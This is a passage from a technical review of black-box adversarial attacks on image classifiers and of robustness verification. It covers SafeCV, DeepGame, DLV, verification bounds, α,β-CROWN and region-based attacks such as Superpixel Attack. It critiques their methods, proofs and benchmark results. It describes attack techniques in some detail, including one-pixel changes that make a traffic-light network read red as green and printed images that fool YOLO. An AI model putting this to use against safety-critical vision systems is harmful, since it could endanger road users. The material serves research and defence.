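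In this example, the bonus determines the choice and the rewards have little effect. That is typical here, because the reward, 1 divided by the number of changes, is usually small. If there were only two keypoints, one needing 10 changes on average and the other 20, the formula would still give about 360 of the first 1,000 tries to the worse one. The runs that Wicker and colleagues plot last only 8 to 50 iterations, so with the formula as printed, the search would have had little chance of identifying the better keypoints.

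Wu and colleagues later replaced the average reward in the formula with the permitted distance divided by the average distance. With a limit of 30 changes, the same two keypoints would score 3 and 1.5 before the bonus, so the difference between them counts from the start. Their version also chooses each child with probability proportional to its score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

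The time limits are another reason to think that the tree contributed little. When SafeCV was compared with other attacks, it had 20 seconds for each move and 60 seconds for the whole image. It could therefore commit to three moves at most, but the adversarial digits had about 14 changes on average. Most of these changes must have come from moves that the search had not committed to, including those in the random plays. To a large extent, SafeCV was probably sampling plays around the keypoints and keeping the best one.

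### Digits and small photographs

Wicker and colleagues ran SafeCV on 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, allowing one minute per picture and accepting any wrong class as a success. The average L0 distance was 14.1 for the digits and 9 for the photographs. In their comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 8.5 for the digits and 5.8 for the photographs, while two versions of JSMA averaged 17 and 20 for the digits and 25 and 20 for the photographs. SafeCV's averages fell between those of the two white-box attacks, although it had no access to the networks' gradients.

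The comparison is loose because the figures for both rivals come from Carlini and Wagner's paper, not from running the attacks on the networks used to test SafeCV. The 5.8 also counts pixels, while the 9 supposedly counts dimensions. SafeCV changes a whole pixel at each move, so 9 dimensions would be only about three pixels, which would beat Carlini and Wagner's 5.8. The SafeCV paper draws the opposite conclusion, which suggests that the 9 may be a number of pixels.

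Wu and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the keypoint game, later compared the attacks, counting pixels for all of them. They used the first 1,000 test pictures from each collection, kept those that the network classified correctly, and allowed ten minutes for each. DeepGame is their own program, and L0-TRE comes from *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018).

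| Attack | Pixels changed, MNIST | Pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | Seconds per picture, MNIST | Seconds per picture, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 2.86 | 4.06 | 5.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.07 | 3.52 | 17.06 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 2.62 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 3.52 | 180.79 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 9.19 | 12.37 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 19.61 | 3.16 | 0.79 |

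SafeCV still needs more changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack and fewer than JSMA. On digits, however, it now needs about four times as many as Carlini and Wagner's attack, up from less than twice as many in the first comparison. The average of 9.19 pixels for the small photographs also supports the suspicion about the earlier figure of 9, although the networks and settings were different.

SafeCV's speed advantage also shrank in the later test, where JSMA was faster than SafeCV on both datasets and Carlini and Wagner's attack was faster on the small photographs. The 2017 paper had reported that JSMA takes several minutes per picture and that Carlini and Wagner's attack is ten times slower than JSMA.

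### Traffic lights and larger photographs

SafeCV's most striking results are for a network that recognises traffic lights. Nexar, a company that collects dashboard-camera pictures, released more than 18,000 of them for a competition, each labelled as showing a green light, a red light or no light. Wicker and colleagues tested the winning network, which was more than 90% accurate. Its input pictures have 112×112 pixels, or 37,632 dimensions. On 1,000 pictures, SafeCV changed the network's label by altering an average of 4.85 dimensions and took 0.303 seconds per picture.

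They then tried to make the network classify the pictures as green. It already did so for about half of them. SafeCV succeeded on all 500 of the others, changing an average of 3.23 dimensions and taking an average of 0.21 seconds per picture. Each move alters all three channels of a pixel, so this usually means changing a single pixel. In one case, changing one pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 95% confidence.

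The targeted search needed fewer changes than the untargeted one, probably because the untargeted average includes the pictures the network already saw as green. If the untargeted search did at least as well as the targeted one on the other pictures, the green ones must have needed about 6.5 dimensions on average. It was apparently easier to push the network towards green, the more dangerous direction, than away from it. Wu and colleagues, who report the same figures, add that the example is somewhat artificial because a real car's controller would also use other sensors.

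These results are stronger evidence that the network is easy to fool than that keypoints help the search. In some of these pictures, the search needed at most eight simulations to find a single pixel that changes the label, so such pixels can hardly be rare near the keypoints. They may be just as common elsewhere, in which case a random search would also have found one quickly.

For ImageNet photographs, Wicker and colleagues give only a few examples, all with the VGG16 network. After 113 pixels were changed, the network classified a great white shark as a tiger shark with 42% confidence. It classified a crutch as a bakery after 143 pixel changes, and a pinwheel as a radio telescope after 287, though with only 21% confidence. Those 287 pixels are less than 0.6% of the picture. The paper gives no success rate or average number of changes for this network. Single random plays aimed at particular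 classes, with no refinement afterwards, needed far more changes, from 572 to 2,553 pixels in four examples.

The paper describes these searches as converging, which mostly means that the program stopped finding improvements. In practice, a run ends after a set number of iterations without progress, such as 10 or 20, so a better adversarial image may still exist. For two digits that changed class after two pixel changes, Wicker and colleagues report confirming that the result was optimal. This is easy to check on a small picture. Turning any one of 784 pixels black or white gives at most 1,568 candidates, and if none of them changes the class, two changes are the minimum. The same kind of check is infeasible for a result of 113 changes.

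### The printed photograph

An adversarial image might stop working once it is printed and photographed. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in 2017 that adversarial examples were no cause for worry in self-driving cars' object detectors, because the camera's distance and angle change as the car moves. Wicker and colleagues responded by testing YOLO, a widely used object detector. They photographed traffic lights in Oxford, made one picture adversarial by turning some pixels white, printed it, and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO recognised the lights in the unaltered picture, but in the altered one it mistook them for ovens, microwaves, television screens or, in one case, a pizza.

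This result refutes a claim that adversarial images never survive a change of viewpoint. It doesn't show how often they survive, because the test used only one altered picture and a few photographs of it.

Wicker and colleagues also credit the result to SIFT, which finds much the same keypoints when a picture is rotated or resized. But even if a keypoint is stable, a change near it won't necessarily keep fooling a network. The changes may have survived because they were strong. A white dot on a dark casing is much more likely to survive printing than a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. Making equally strong changes away from the keypoints would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

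### Are keypoints the right places to look?

The method assumes that SIFT keypoints are a good proxy for what people see and, separately, that they mark the places where a network is easiest to fool. The paper provides little direct evidence for either assumption.

Wicker and colleagues call SIFT "a reasonable proxy for human perception", but they run no tests with people. Lowe designed SIFT to match objects between photographs, which requires spots that a program can find again, whether or not a person would notice them. If keypoints do mark what people notice, changes there would be harder to hide. The perception term in the reward would then penalize the changes that the sampling favors. The comparison with other attacks avoids this conflict only because it leaves that term out.

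The argument for the second assumption is that any visual system must rely on the structure of a picture, so disturbing that structure should cause mistakes. This is plausible, but a network may rely on different structures from the ones SIFT finds. Wicker and colleagues warn against treating the two as identical, and expect the tree search to make up for the difference by learning which keypoints affect the network's output. The search may not have learned much, because it runs for only a few dozen iterations and its exploration bonus outweighs the rewards.

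*SIFT-Graph* (2025) uses keypoints for the opposite purpose, to anchor a defence against adversarial images. It reports that SIFT's descriptions change relatively little under small perturbations, and that keypoints may shift slightly but stay on corners and edges. The two uses are compatible because SIFT can find the same corner before and after a change that fools the network. But if keypoints barely move while the network's output changes, SIFT and the network must be responding to different things in the picture.

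The most useful missing experiment is the same search with uniform sampling. Wicker and colleagues state that the tree search would still learn where to look if it started from a random distribution, only more slowly, but they show no run that measures the difference. For MNIST, uniform sampling alone would be too easy to beat, because much of a digit picture is empty background and any method that stays near the strokes might do better, with or without SIFT. A stricter control would keep the keypoints' sizes and weights but move them to random places on or near the strokes.

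The later comparison by Wu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether keypoints help, although the methods it compares also differ in other ways. L0-TRE does not use keypoints. It alters each pixel separately, runs the network on the results and ranks the pixels by how much the network's confidence drops. It then makes the changes in that order until the label changes, and undoes any that were unnecessary. DeepGame also ranks pixels by how sensitive the network is to them, and searches with a version of A*, a path-finding algorithm. Both needed less than half as many changes as SafeCV on digits and less than a third as many on small photographs.

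L0-TRE was also about 70 times as fast as SafeCV on digits, and 357 times as fast in its developers' own test. Measuring every pixel's effect is practical for images this small, especially since a graphics card can process many altered copies at once. An ImageNet photograph has 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit, so a shortcut like SIFT would save more work there, provided it pointed to the right pixels.

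These results suggest that querying the network works better than guessing from the picture, but the search methods also differ, which alone can make a large difference. DLV ran with settings named after a two-player SIFT game, apparently on the picture itself instead of on the hidden layers. It changed less than half as many pixels as SafeCV on both collections, but took about 15 times as long on digits and six times as long on photographs. Both programs appear to have used SIFT, so the gap must come from something else, such as the extra time or the details of the search.

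Searches that use no image features are another baseline for keypoint search. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) reports that a simple attack without gradients can succeed with a small number of queries. Wicker and colleagues describe that attack as a random search around the picture, and note that it is sometimes efficient and can even indicate the salient areas. They do not include it in their comparison.

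*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that picks at random from a fixed set of directions at right angles to one another, such as one for each dimension of the picture. It tries a small step forwards or backwards along that direction and keeps the step if the correct class becomes less likely. The attack takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and Guo and colleagues found that it uses queries very efficiently, even against Google's commercial image-recognition service. This shows that a black-box search can be efficient without keypoints. The attack relies on the model's scores, however, so keypoints could still be useful in the label-only setting.

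The traffic-light network would be a good place to test the assumption directly, because changing a single pixel is often enough to fool it. Turning each of the 12,544 pixels black and then white takes 25,088 queries per picture, or about 25 seconds at 1,000 queries a second. This would find every pixel that changes the label when turned black or white. Comparing the locations of these pixels with the SIFT mixture would show whether they lie near keypoints more often than by chance.

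## Bounding the distance to the nearest adversarial example

Every adversarial image a search finds puts an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one. If SafeCV fools a network by changing nine pixels, the nearest adversarial image is at most nine pixel changes away, though it may be only one away. A lower limit is harder to establish because it requires proof that every closer image keeps its class. SafeCV's developers worked on this problem before and after building it, each time using features to organise the search.

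### Searching layer by layer

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presented DLV, a program meant to search the whole neighbourhood of an image. A neighbourhood contains infinitely many points, so DLV crosses it in fixed steps, each of which raises or lowers some of the values by a set amount. DLV follows the possible sequences of steps until they leave the neighbourhood, and checks the network's answer after each step.

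Checking the image's class after each step is enough only if the class cannot change and change back during the step. Huang and colleagues call such steps minimal and prove that an exhaustive search using them will find an adversarial example if there is one. They concede that computing minimal steps is impractical.

A coarse step can miss a change of class, even in two dimensions. One of their networks classifies points as above or below a curve. They drew a square around the point (3.59, 1.11), reaching one unit in each direction, and a step of one unit gave nine points to check. The curve crosses the square, but all nine points had the same class. DLV then moved to the network's first hidden layer, chose two of its 20 neurons and took new steps there. One of the resulting points, mapped back to the input, had the other class.

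This is why DLV works through the layers in order. The steps in each layer should be at least as fine as those in the layer before, so that a change missed in one layer may show up in a later one. DLV chooses the steps with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. It also uses the solver to look for an image that would produce a given set of activations, and discards activations that no image produces. Exact refinement led to steps so small that the search took too long, so DLV uses an approximate version, which weakens the guarantee further.

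The number of dimensions is the other obstacle. The first hidden layer of the MNIST network has 21,632 activations, and DLV changes at most 150 of them, choosing those furthest from the layer's average. Altering 100 or fewer was enough to change the class of most digits. On VGG16, DLV could alter 20,000 of the 3,211,264 activations in the second layer. It turned one street sign into a "bird house" by altering 6,346 of them and labelled another street sign safe. "Safe" means only that none of the steps DLV checked in those 20,000 activations changed the class, so an adversarial image could still lie near the picture.

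DLV also divides the chosen values into groups, called features, and assumes that the groups act independently. With ten groups of ten values, each of which can be in one of two states, a joint search has 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, while searching each group separately takes only 10,240 in total. However, the assumption is often false. In the earlier three-pixel example for JSMA, brightening pixels 1 and 3 together changed the class, but brightening either one alone did not. If those pixels were in different groups, checking each group separately would miss the change.

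### Maximum safe radius and feature robustness

DeepGame, the later program by Wu and colleagues, searches the picture itself and can combine changes from different features. It assigns every dimension to exactly one feature, which Wu and colleagues say partitions the dimensions rather than reducing their number. In the terms used here it is soft guidance, because the search can change any pixel. It restricts the values more, since it can only move each one up or down in steps of a fixed size τ.

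The program estimates two distances. The maximum safe radius is the distance from the original image x to its nearest adversarial example:

MSR(x) = the smallest ‖x − x′‖ over all adversarial examples x′ within the limit d.

If there are no adversarial examples within distance d, the definition sets the radius to a value just above d. The other distance, feature robustness, measures how much an attacker has to change the picture when someone else chooses which part can be changed.

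Wu and colleagues illustrate both with a photograph divided into sky, trees, cat and grass. For simplicity, they measure distance by the number of pixels changed. The nearest adversarial image is two pixel changes away, so the maximum safe radius is 2, but an attacker who can change pixels in only one feature must change more of them.

| Feature the attacker may change | Pixels needed |
|---|---|
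| Any combination | 2 |
| Sky | 3 |
| Cat | 3 |
| Trees | 4 |
| Grass | 5 |

Changing two pixels within a single feature never produces an adversarial image, so the two pixels changed in the nearest adversarial image must lie in different features. A search that treated the features as independent would overestimate the distance as 3.

Feature robustness is the largest of the single-feature distances, which is 5, for the grass. An attacker with a budget of seven pixels can succeed using any one feature, but an attacker with a budget of four would fail if a defender could confine the changes to the grass. Defenders can rarely do this, so feature robustness is more useful for comparing parts of a picture than for judging whether the picture is safe. Unlike the maximum safe radius, it also depends on how the software divides the picture.

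In the game, Player I picks a feature and Player II changes a value inside it. Player II always aims for the nearest adversarial image. Player I cooperates for the maximum safe radius, picking the features that help Player II most, but competes for feature robustness, picking the features that help least.

The competitive game can give a higher value than the formal definition, although the paper states that the two are equal. In the definition, Player II may change any number of values in the chosen feature in one move. If Player I picks grass, Player II can make all five changes at once, and the result is 5. In the game, each move changes one value by one step, so Player I can switch to the trees after Player II has made four changes to the grass.

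### Closing in from both sides

DeepGame uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for adversarial images, and its upper bound is the distance to the closest one found so far. The bound never gets worse as the search runs longer. For feature robustness, DeepGame keeps the closest adversarial image found in each feature and uses the largest of those distances as the bound.

It computes a lower bound on the maximum safe radius with A*, a path-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of the images it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest estimated total distance, which is the distance already covered plus an estimate of the remaining distance. If the estimate of the remaining distance is never too high, it is called admissible, and A* cannot miss a closer adversarial image on the grid of permitted values.

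The guess comes from the network's Lipschitz constants. A class's Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much the network's confidence in that class can change per unit of distance. Suppose the network gives the current class a lead of g over its closest rival, and let H be the largest sum of the current class's constant and any rival's. The lead cannot shrink faster than H per unit of distance, so the nearest change of class is at least

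g / H

away. With a lead of 0.6 and constants of 2 and 1, that is 0.2. Applied to the original picture, this formula gives a lower bound immediately, and the bound covers every nearby image, whether or not it is on the grid.

A* is meant to improve on this by searching outwards. Once it has checked every grid image up to a certain distance without finding an adversarial one, DeepGame reports that distance as the lower bound. The number of images to check grows quickly with distance. A digit with 784 pixels has up to 1,568 grid images one step away, about 1.2 million two steps away and more than 600 million three steps away.

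In the competitive game, alpha-beta pruning replaces A*. It is a standard method for games such as chess, and it skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the search has already established that the grass in the example photograph needs five changes. Once it finds an adversarial image with three changes in the sky, it can stop searching the sky. Two changes might be enough there, but the sky already needs fewer changes than the grass, so it cannot be the most robust feature.

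### What a grid can prove

The results of checking grid images extend to the images between them only if we also know how far an image can be from the grid and how much the network's output can change over that distance.

The grid divides the space of images into small cubes with sides of length τ. The point furthest from any grid image is the centre of a cube, which differs from the nearest corner by τ/2 in every dimension. With n dimensions, the L2 distance from the centre to the corner is

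r = √(n × (τ/2)²) = ½τ√n.

Balls of radius r around the grid images therefore leave no gaps between them. Within each ball, the lead of the current class can shrink by at most rH. The whole ball has the same class if rH ≤ g, which means that the step must satisfy

τ ≤ 2g / (H√n).

Suppose this holds at every grid image, and the nearest adversarial example is at distance m from the original image. The grid image closest to that example is at most r away from it and has the same class, so it is also adversarial. The nearest adversarial grid image is therefore at most m + r from the original. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search overestimates the maximum safe radius by at most ½τ√n.

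For τ = 0.1, this error bound is 1.4 for an MNIST digit, where √n is 28, and about 19.4 for a 224×224 colour picture. An error of 19.4 is too large to be useful, because brightening every value in such a picture by ten levels out of 256 gives an L2 distance of only about 15.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem's condition, that each ball has a single class, can hold only if no grid image within the limit is adversarial. For a digit, r is 14 times the grid step, so the ball around each grid image contains its neighbours, which must then share its class. But a chain of neighbours connects the original to any adversarial grid image within the limit, and the class has to change somewhere along that chain. The theorem therefore never provides an error margin for an adversarial image that the search has found.

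The grid search can still support a proof that no adversarial examples exist nearby. If every grid image within distance d keeps the original's class by a large enough lead, no adversarial example of any kind lies within d − ½τ√n. With τ = 0.1, the search must go beyond a distance of 1.4 to prove anything about a digit. At exactly that distance, about 10^190 grid images differ from the original by one step in 196 pixels. A smaller τ shortens the distance the search must cover but adds grid images in every dimension.

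### The error in the 2017 theorem

Wicker and colleagues had stated a similar guarantee for SafeCV, using L1 distance. According to their theorem, if the step is small enough and no grid image is adversarial, no adversarial example exists within the limit. Their proof relies on balls of radius τ/2 around the grid images.

That radius is correct for L∞, where only the largest single change counts. Under L1 the changes add up, so the centre of a cube is nτ/2 from the nearest grid image. In two dimensions with τ = 0.1, the centre is 0.1 away but the balls reach only 0.05, so they cover half of the square. In n dimensions they cover a fraction 1/n! of the space, which is a sixth for three dimensions and about one part in 10^1930 for a digit image. The check could therefore miss an adversarial example almost anywhere in the space.

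The paper notes that balls defined by a different distance have to cover the whole region, but it does not check that they do for L1. With the correct radius, the permitted step is 784 times smaller for a digit image and 150,528 times smaller for a 224×224 colour image.

The theorem also bases the step on the smallest change in confidence that can accompany a change of class, taken over all possible pairs of images. In a continuous network that minimum is zero, because two images on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close, so the permitted step would also be zero. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the minimum from training and test images, which gives a usable number but not a proof. Wu and colleagues avoid both problems by using the right radius for each distance and the top class's actual lead in confidence at each grid image.

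### How close the bounds came

Wu and colleagues plot the two bounds for a handwritten 4. After a few iterations, the upper bound on the L2 distance was 2.84, which is about the same as switching eight pixels from black to white. The lower bound was 0.012, which is equivalent to changing a single pixel by three levels out of 256. The nearest adversarial image could be anywhere between the two. Each iteration of the tree search typically took minutes, while iterations of A* went from minutes to hours as the tree grew.

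They then tested how the gap depends on the number of dimensions. They divided the same digit into ten features and allowed changes in two, then in more, up to all ten, starting with those that had the fewest pixels. Every run had ten iterations of tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap widened as they added features, as one would expect from the size of the grid. The program can in theory close the gap completely, but this would take far too long for a whole picture.

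The bounds on feature robustness were closer together. The program divided a small photograph of a ship into ten features. For this image, the upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 to 1.75 in three iterations, and the lower bound was about 0.5. In three of the ten features, changing a single value was enough to fool the network.

In each of five features of a speed-limit sign, changing a single pixel was enough to create an adversarial image. The tree search failed to find an adversarial image in at least one other feature, and the paper counts this as a win for Player I. That is too generous, because a failed search doesn't prove that the feature is robust.

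DeepGame can form its features from SIFT keypoints, from superpixels, or by grouping pixels that have a similar effect on the network's output (their sensitivity). The experiments on these bounds all used the sensitivity method, which requires many queries to the network. In the ship image, the most sensitive pixels roughly traced the ship's outline.

### DeepGame as an attack

DeepGame did much better at finding adversarial images than at proving their absence. In the previous section's comparison of six programs, it changed the fewest pixels per digit. It was also more consistent than SafeCV, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels compared with SafeCV's 17.8.

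To get these results, Wu and colleagues gave up the lower bound. They multiplied A*'s guess of the remaining distance by a constant, so it could be an overestimate. This pushes the search towards images where the network's lead is already small and finds adversarial images sooner, but A* can no longer rule out a closer one. The comparison also uses L0 distance, which the paper's guarantees do not cover.

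Part of DeepGame's lead over SafeCV may come from A* rather than better features. Since DeepGame also accepts SIFT features, running it twice with the same search and different features would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

Wu and colleagues describe their approach as mainly black-box because the search needs only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant. But a constant that supports a proof normally has to come from the network's parameters. It must be an upper bound on how fast the network's output can change, and queries, however many are made, can only establish a lower bound.

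### Complete verification today

The leading programs now use the parameters directly, without a grid. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either finds an adversarial example in a region or proves that there is none. A program called α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, ranked first in both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 contest.

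Bound propagation bounds the outputs that a region of inputs can produce. For each neuron, the program finds one linear function of the inputs that is never above the neuron's value and one that is never below it, and uses these to bound the next layer. A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative is already linear over the region. If its input can have either sign, the program encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For an input x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) lies between ax and (x + 1)/2 for any slope a from 0 to 1. The program adjusts such slopes to make the final bound as tight as it can.

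If the bounds show that the correct class always scores highest, the proof is finished. Otherwise the program branches. It picks a neuron that could be on or off and calculates new bounds for each case.

A small example shows why branching helps. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1, and the correct class leads by 0.2 plus the first neuron minus the second. The neurons cancel out, so the lead is always 0.2. Bound propagation treats them separately and can guarantee only

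0.2 + ax − (x + 1)/2.

The best slope is a = ½, which gives −0.3, so the proof fails. Splitting the problem at x = 0 makes the bounds exact in each half, because both neurons are 0 for negative x and both equal x for positive x. The bounds then give a lead of 0.2, which completes the proof.

Each bound covers every image in its region, including those that would fall between grid points. The number of cases depends on how many neurons the program has to split, and in the worst case doubles with every split. A user can bracket the maximum safe radius by running the program repeatedly with larger or smaller regions.

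The contests are a good guide to the size of the networks that people now try to verify. CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and VGG16 networks appeared in both years. These are the 2026 figures for some of the image classifiers.

| Network | Parameters | Input values | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 |
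| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

In the main part of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. These totals are a poor measure of how well the programs work on large image classifiers, because 1,080 of the questions concern tiny sentence classifiers with 30 inputs.

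Ladner and colleagues describe a larger test that is more informative about images. It ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The program ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, or 5%. For one CIFAR-10 network, it proved that 66% of the test pictures were classified correctly and would still be if every value changed by up to two levels out of 256. For a single picture, this proof rules out adversarial examples among up to 5^3,072 images, a number with more than 2,100 digits.

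These networks had special training that makes them easier to verify but less accurate on unaltered pictures. The same CIFAR-10 network classifies only 84% of such pictures correctly. A wider version reaches 85%, but the program ran out of time on 14% of its pictures and could prove robustness for only 60%. When the training aimed at changes of up to eight levels, accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped to about 57%.

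A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. By the organisers' count, NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. One set of questions contains hidden adversarial examples to catch programs that declare a network safe when it isn't. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

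A verifier might still be able to answer questions about the largest networks if the allowed changes are restricted. The VGG16 questions have an average time limit of 20 minutes, and the easiest ones allow changes to only one pixel. The person who proposed them chose the pixels at random, so a proof for a few pixels doesn't apply to the rest of the image.

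## Changing superpixels and salient regions instead of pixels

Changing a single pixel rarely has much effect on a network's scores, so an attacker who tests pixels one at a time learns little from each query. Several score-based attacks change a whole region at once. (DeepGame can divide a picture into superpixels too, but it still changes individual values inside them.)

Region-based attacks follow two designs. Superpixel Attack divides the whole picture into regions, changes all of them, and keeps splitting them into smaller ones. Saliency Attack and similar methods leave most of the picture unchanged and alter the parts that seem to matter most for the label. These changes are harder to see, but the attacks tend to fail more often.

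### Two choices for each value

Superpixel Attack and its main rivals work under an L∞ limit, which lets each value in the picture change by up to ε, but they use only the two extremes, +ε and −ε. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, explain why this restriction does little to weaken the attacks. For small changes, the network's error is roughly a linear function of the picture, and a linear function on a cube has its maximum at a corner, where every value is at one of its limits. When Moon, An and Song ran projected gradient descent on small photographs until it converged, most of the changes ended up at +ε or −ε.

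That still leaves 2^150,528 combinations of signs for a 224×224 colour picture. The attacks therefore give all the values in a block the same sign, flip that sign, and check whether the network's error rises. They differ mainly in how they choose the blocks.

Moon and colleagues' Parsimonious attack divides each colour channel of a 256×256 pattern into 32×32-pixel blocks, so it starts with only 192 signs to choose. It looks for the sign flips that raise the error most, then cuts every block into four and continues with the smaller blocks.

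*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) presents SignHunter, which flips every sign in the picture, then those in each half, each quarter and so on. It keeps a flip only if the error rises. Suppose all values matter equally, and the starting signs are right in one half of the picture and wrong in the other. SignHunter then needs three queries to correct them all, while flipping the signs one by one would take more than 150,000.

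*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) places squares at random positions and shrinks them as the search goes on. It uses squares because the first layer of a convolutional network computes each output from a small window of the picture, and a change affects a window most when it fills the whole window. A 6×6 square contains 16 different 3×3 windows, while a 3×12 strip with the same area contains only 10. On an undefended ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with scattered pixels. It also benefits from starting with vertical stripes one pixel wide, to which convolutional networks are particularly sensitive.

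### How SLIC draws the regions

None of these blocks depends on what the picture shows. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2023) argue that the regions should follow the picture's colours. They draw the regions with SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which needs only the picture and so uses no queries.

SLIC places a number of centres at equal intervals across the picture and assigns each pixel to the closest one. It then moves each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, and repeats. "Closest" takes both colour and position into account:

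distance = colour difference + (α / S) × distance in pixels

Here S is the spacing between the original centres, and α sets how much position counts. (The formula in the paper leaves out S, but the usual setting of α = 10 is meant for the formula with S.) SLIC measures colour difference in the LAB colour space, which is designed so that colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people.

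Suppose S is 14 and a pixel lies between two centres. One is 6 pixels away with a colour difference of 30, and the other is 12 pixels away with a colour difference of 5. With α = 10, the combined distances are about 34 and 14, so the pixel joins the centre that is further away but more similar in colour. With α = 1,000, the combined distances are about 459 and 862, so the pixel joins the nearer centre. Position then outweighs colour almost everywhere, and the regions become a grid of squares.

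### Counting the queries

Superpixel Attack first changes the whole picture by −ε. It then uses SLIC to divide the picture into up to 4 regions and treats each region in each colour channel as a separate block, which gives up to 12 blocks. It goes through the blocks in random order, flips the sign of the change in each, and keeps the flip if the error doesn't fall. After the last block, it runs SLIC again with a limit of four times as many regions and repeats the search.

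| Regions per channel | Queries at this level | Total queries | Average region in a 224×224 picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, all channels | 1 | 1 | 50,176 pixels |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 12,544 pixels |
| 16 | 48 | 61 | 3,136 pixels |
| 64 | 192 | 253 | 784 pixels |
| 256 | 768 | 1,021 | 196 pixels |

A run of 100 queries therefore ends early in the 64-region level, and a run of 1,000 ends just before completing the 256-region level. A run may get slightly further because SLIC sometimes returns fewer regions than requested. Even so, the attack controls only about 768 signs at the finest level of the longer run, or one for every 196 values in the picture.

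The regions would keep shrinking towards single pixels if queries were unlimited, so in principle they only guide the search. With 1,000 queries, however, they strictly limit it, because the attack cannot give two neighbouring pixels of similar colour opposite signs unless a region boundary happens to run between them.

Changing large regions can also make a perturbation more robust. Earlier white-box work changed each superpixel uniformly so that the perturbation would survive defences that process the image. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a trade-off in which using more superpixels makes an attack more effective but less robust.

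### Do the colours help?

Oe and colleagues tested whether the regions should be uniform in colour, compact, or both. They measured compactness by dividing a region's area by the area of a circle with the same perimeter. This gives 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a strip four times as long as it is wide.

Their measure of colour variance adds up the squared colour differences from the region's average, takes the square root, and divides by the number of pixels. This favours large regions. A region of 400 pixels scores half as much as a region of 100 pixels with the same spread of colours, although it is no more uniform.

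They ran the attack with ten values of α, from −1,000 to 1,000, using 500 queries per picture on a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks. Negative values reward distance, so a region can end up scattered across the picture. The attack worked best with regions that were compact and varied little in colour.

This is better evidence for superpixels than a comparison with other attacks, because the search rule stays the same while the regions change, and the settings include a plain grid. But it covers only one network, which is also part of the main test.

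### The test on 19 networks

Oe and colleagues ran their main test with 5,000 pictures on 19 ImageNet networks, most of them trained to resist attacks. The limit was ε = 4/255, or four levels out of 256. The table gives the percentage of pictures that three of the networks misclassified after each attack.

| Network | Queries | Parsimonious | Square | SignHunter | Superpixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
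| ResNet-50, undefended | 100 | 33.9 | 47.6 | 50.1 | 47.5 |
| | 1,000 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 80.8 | 87.3 |
| ResNet-50, attack-resistant | 100 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 50.9 | 53.9 |
| | 1,000 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 60.0 |
| Swin-L, attack-resistant | 100 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| | 1,000 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 25.9 | 29.9 |

At 1,000 queries, Superpixel Attack came first on all 19 networks. Its lead over the best rival averaged 2.10 percentage points, or about 105 pictures out of 5,000, and ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 points. At 100 queries, the average lead was 1.65 points. Superpixel Attack fooled 16 of the networks on more pictures after 100 queries than SignHunter did after 1,000.

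The exception was the undefended ResNet-50, where SignHunter was ahead at 100 queries but Superpixel Attack had overtaken it by 1,000. SignHunter divides the picture into horizontal bands, which may have helped it early on for the same reason that stripes help Square Attack.

The percentages include pictures that the network misclassified before the attack. If a network gets 40% of pictures wrong without an attack, for example, a score of 50% means that the attack fooled it on only one in six of the others. This doesn't affect the gaps between the attacks, which are small but very consistent. But stronger attacks can fool the network on many more of the same pictures.

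It is harder to say how much of Superpixel Attack's lead comes from the superpixels, because the attack also has its own search rule and the main test does not include a version of it with square blocks.

### Confining the changes to the main object

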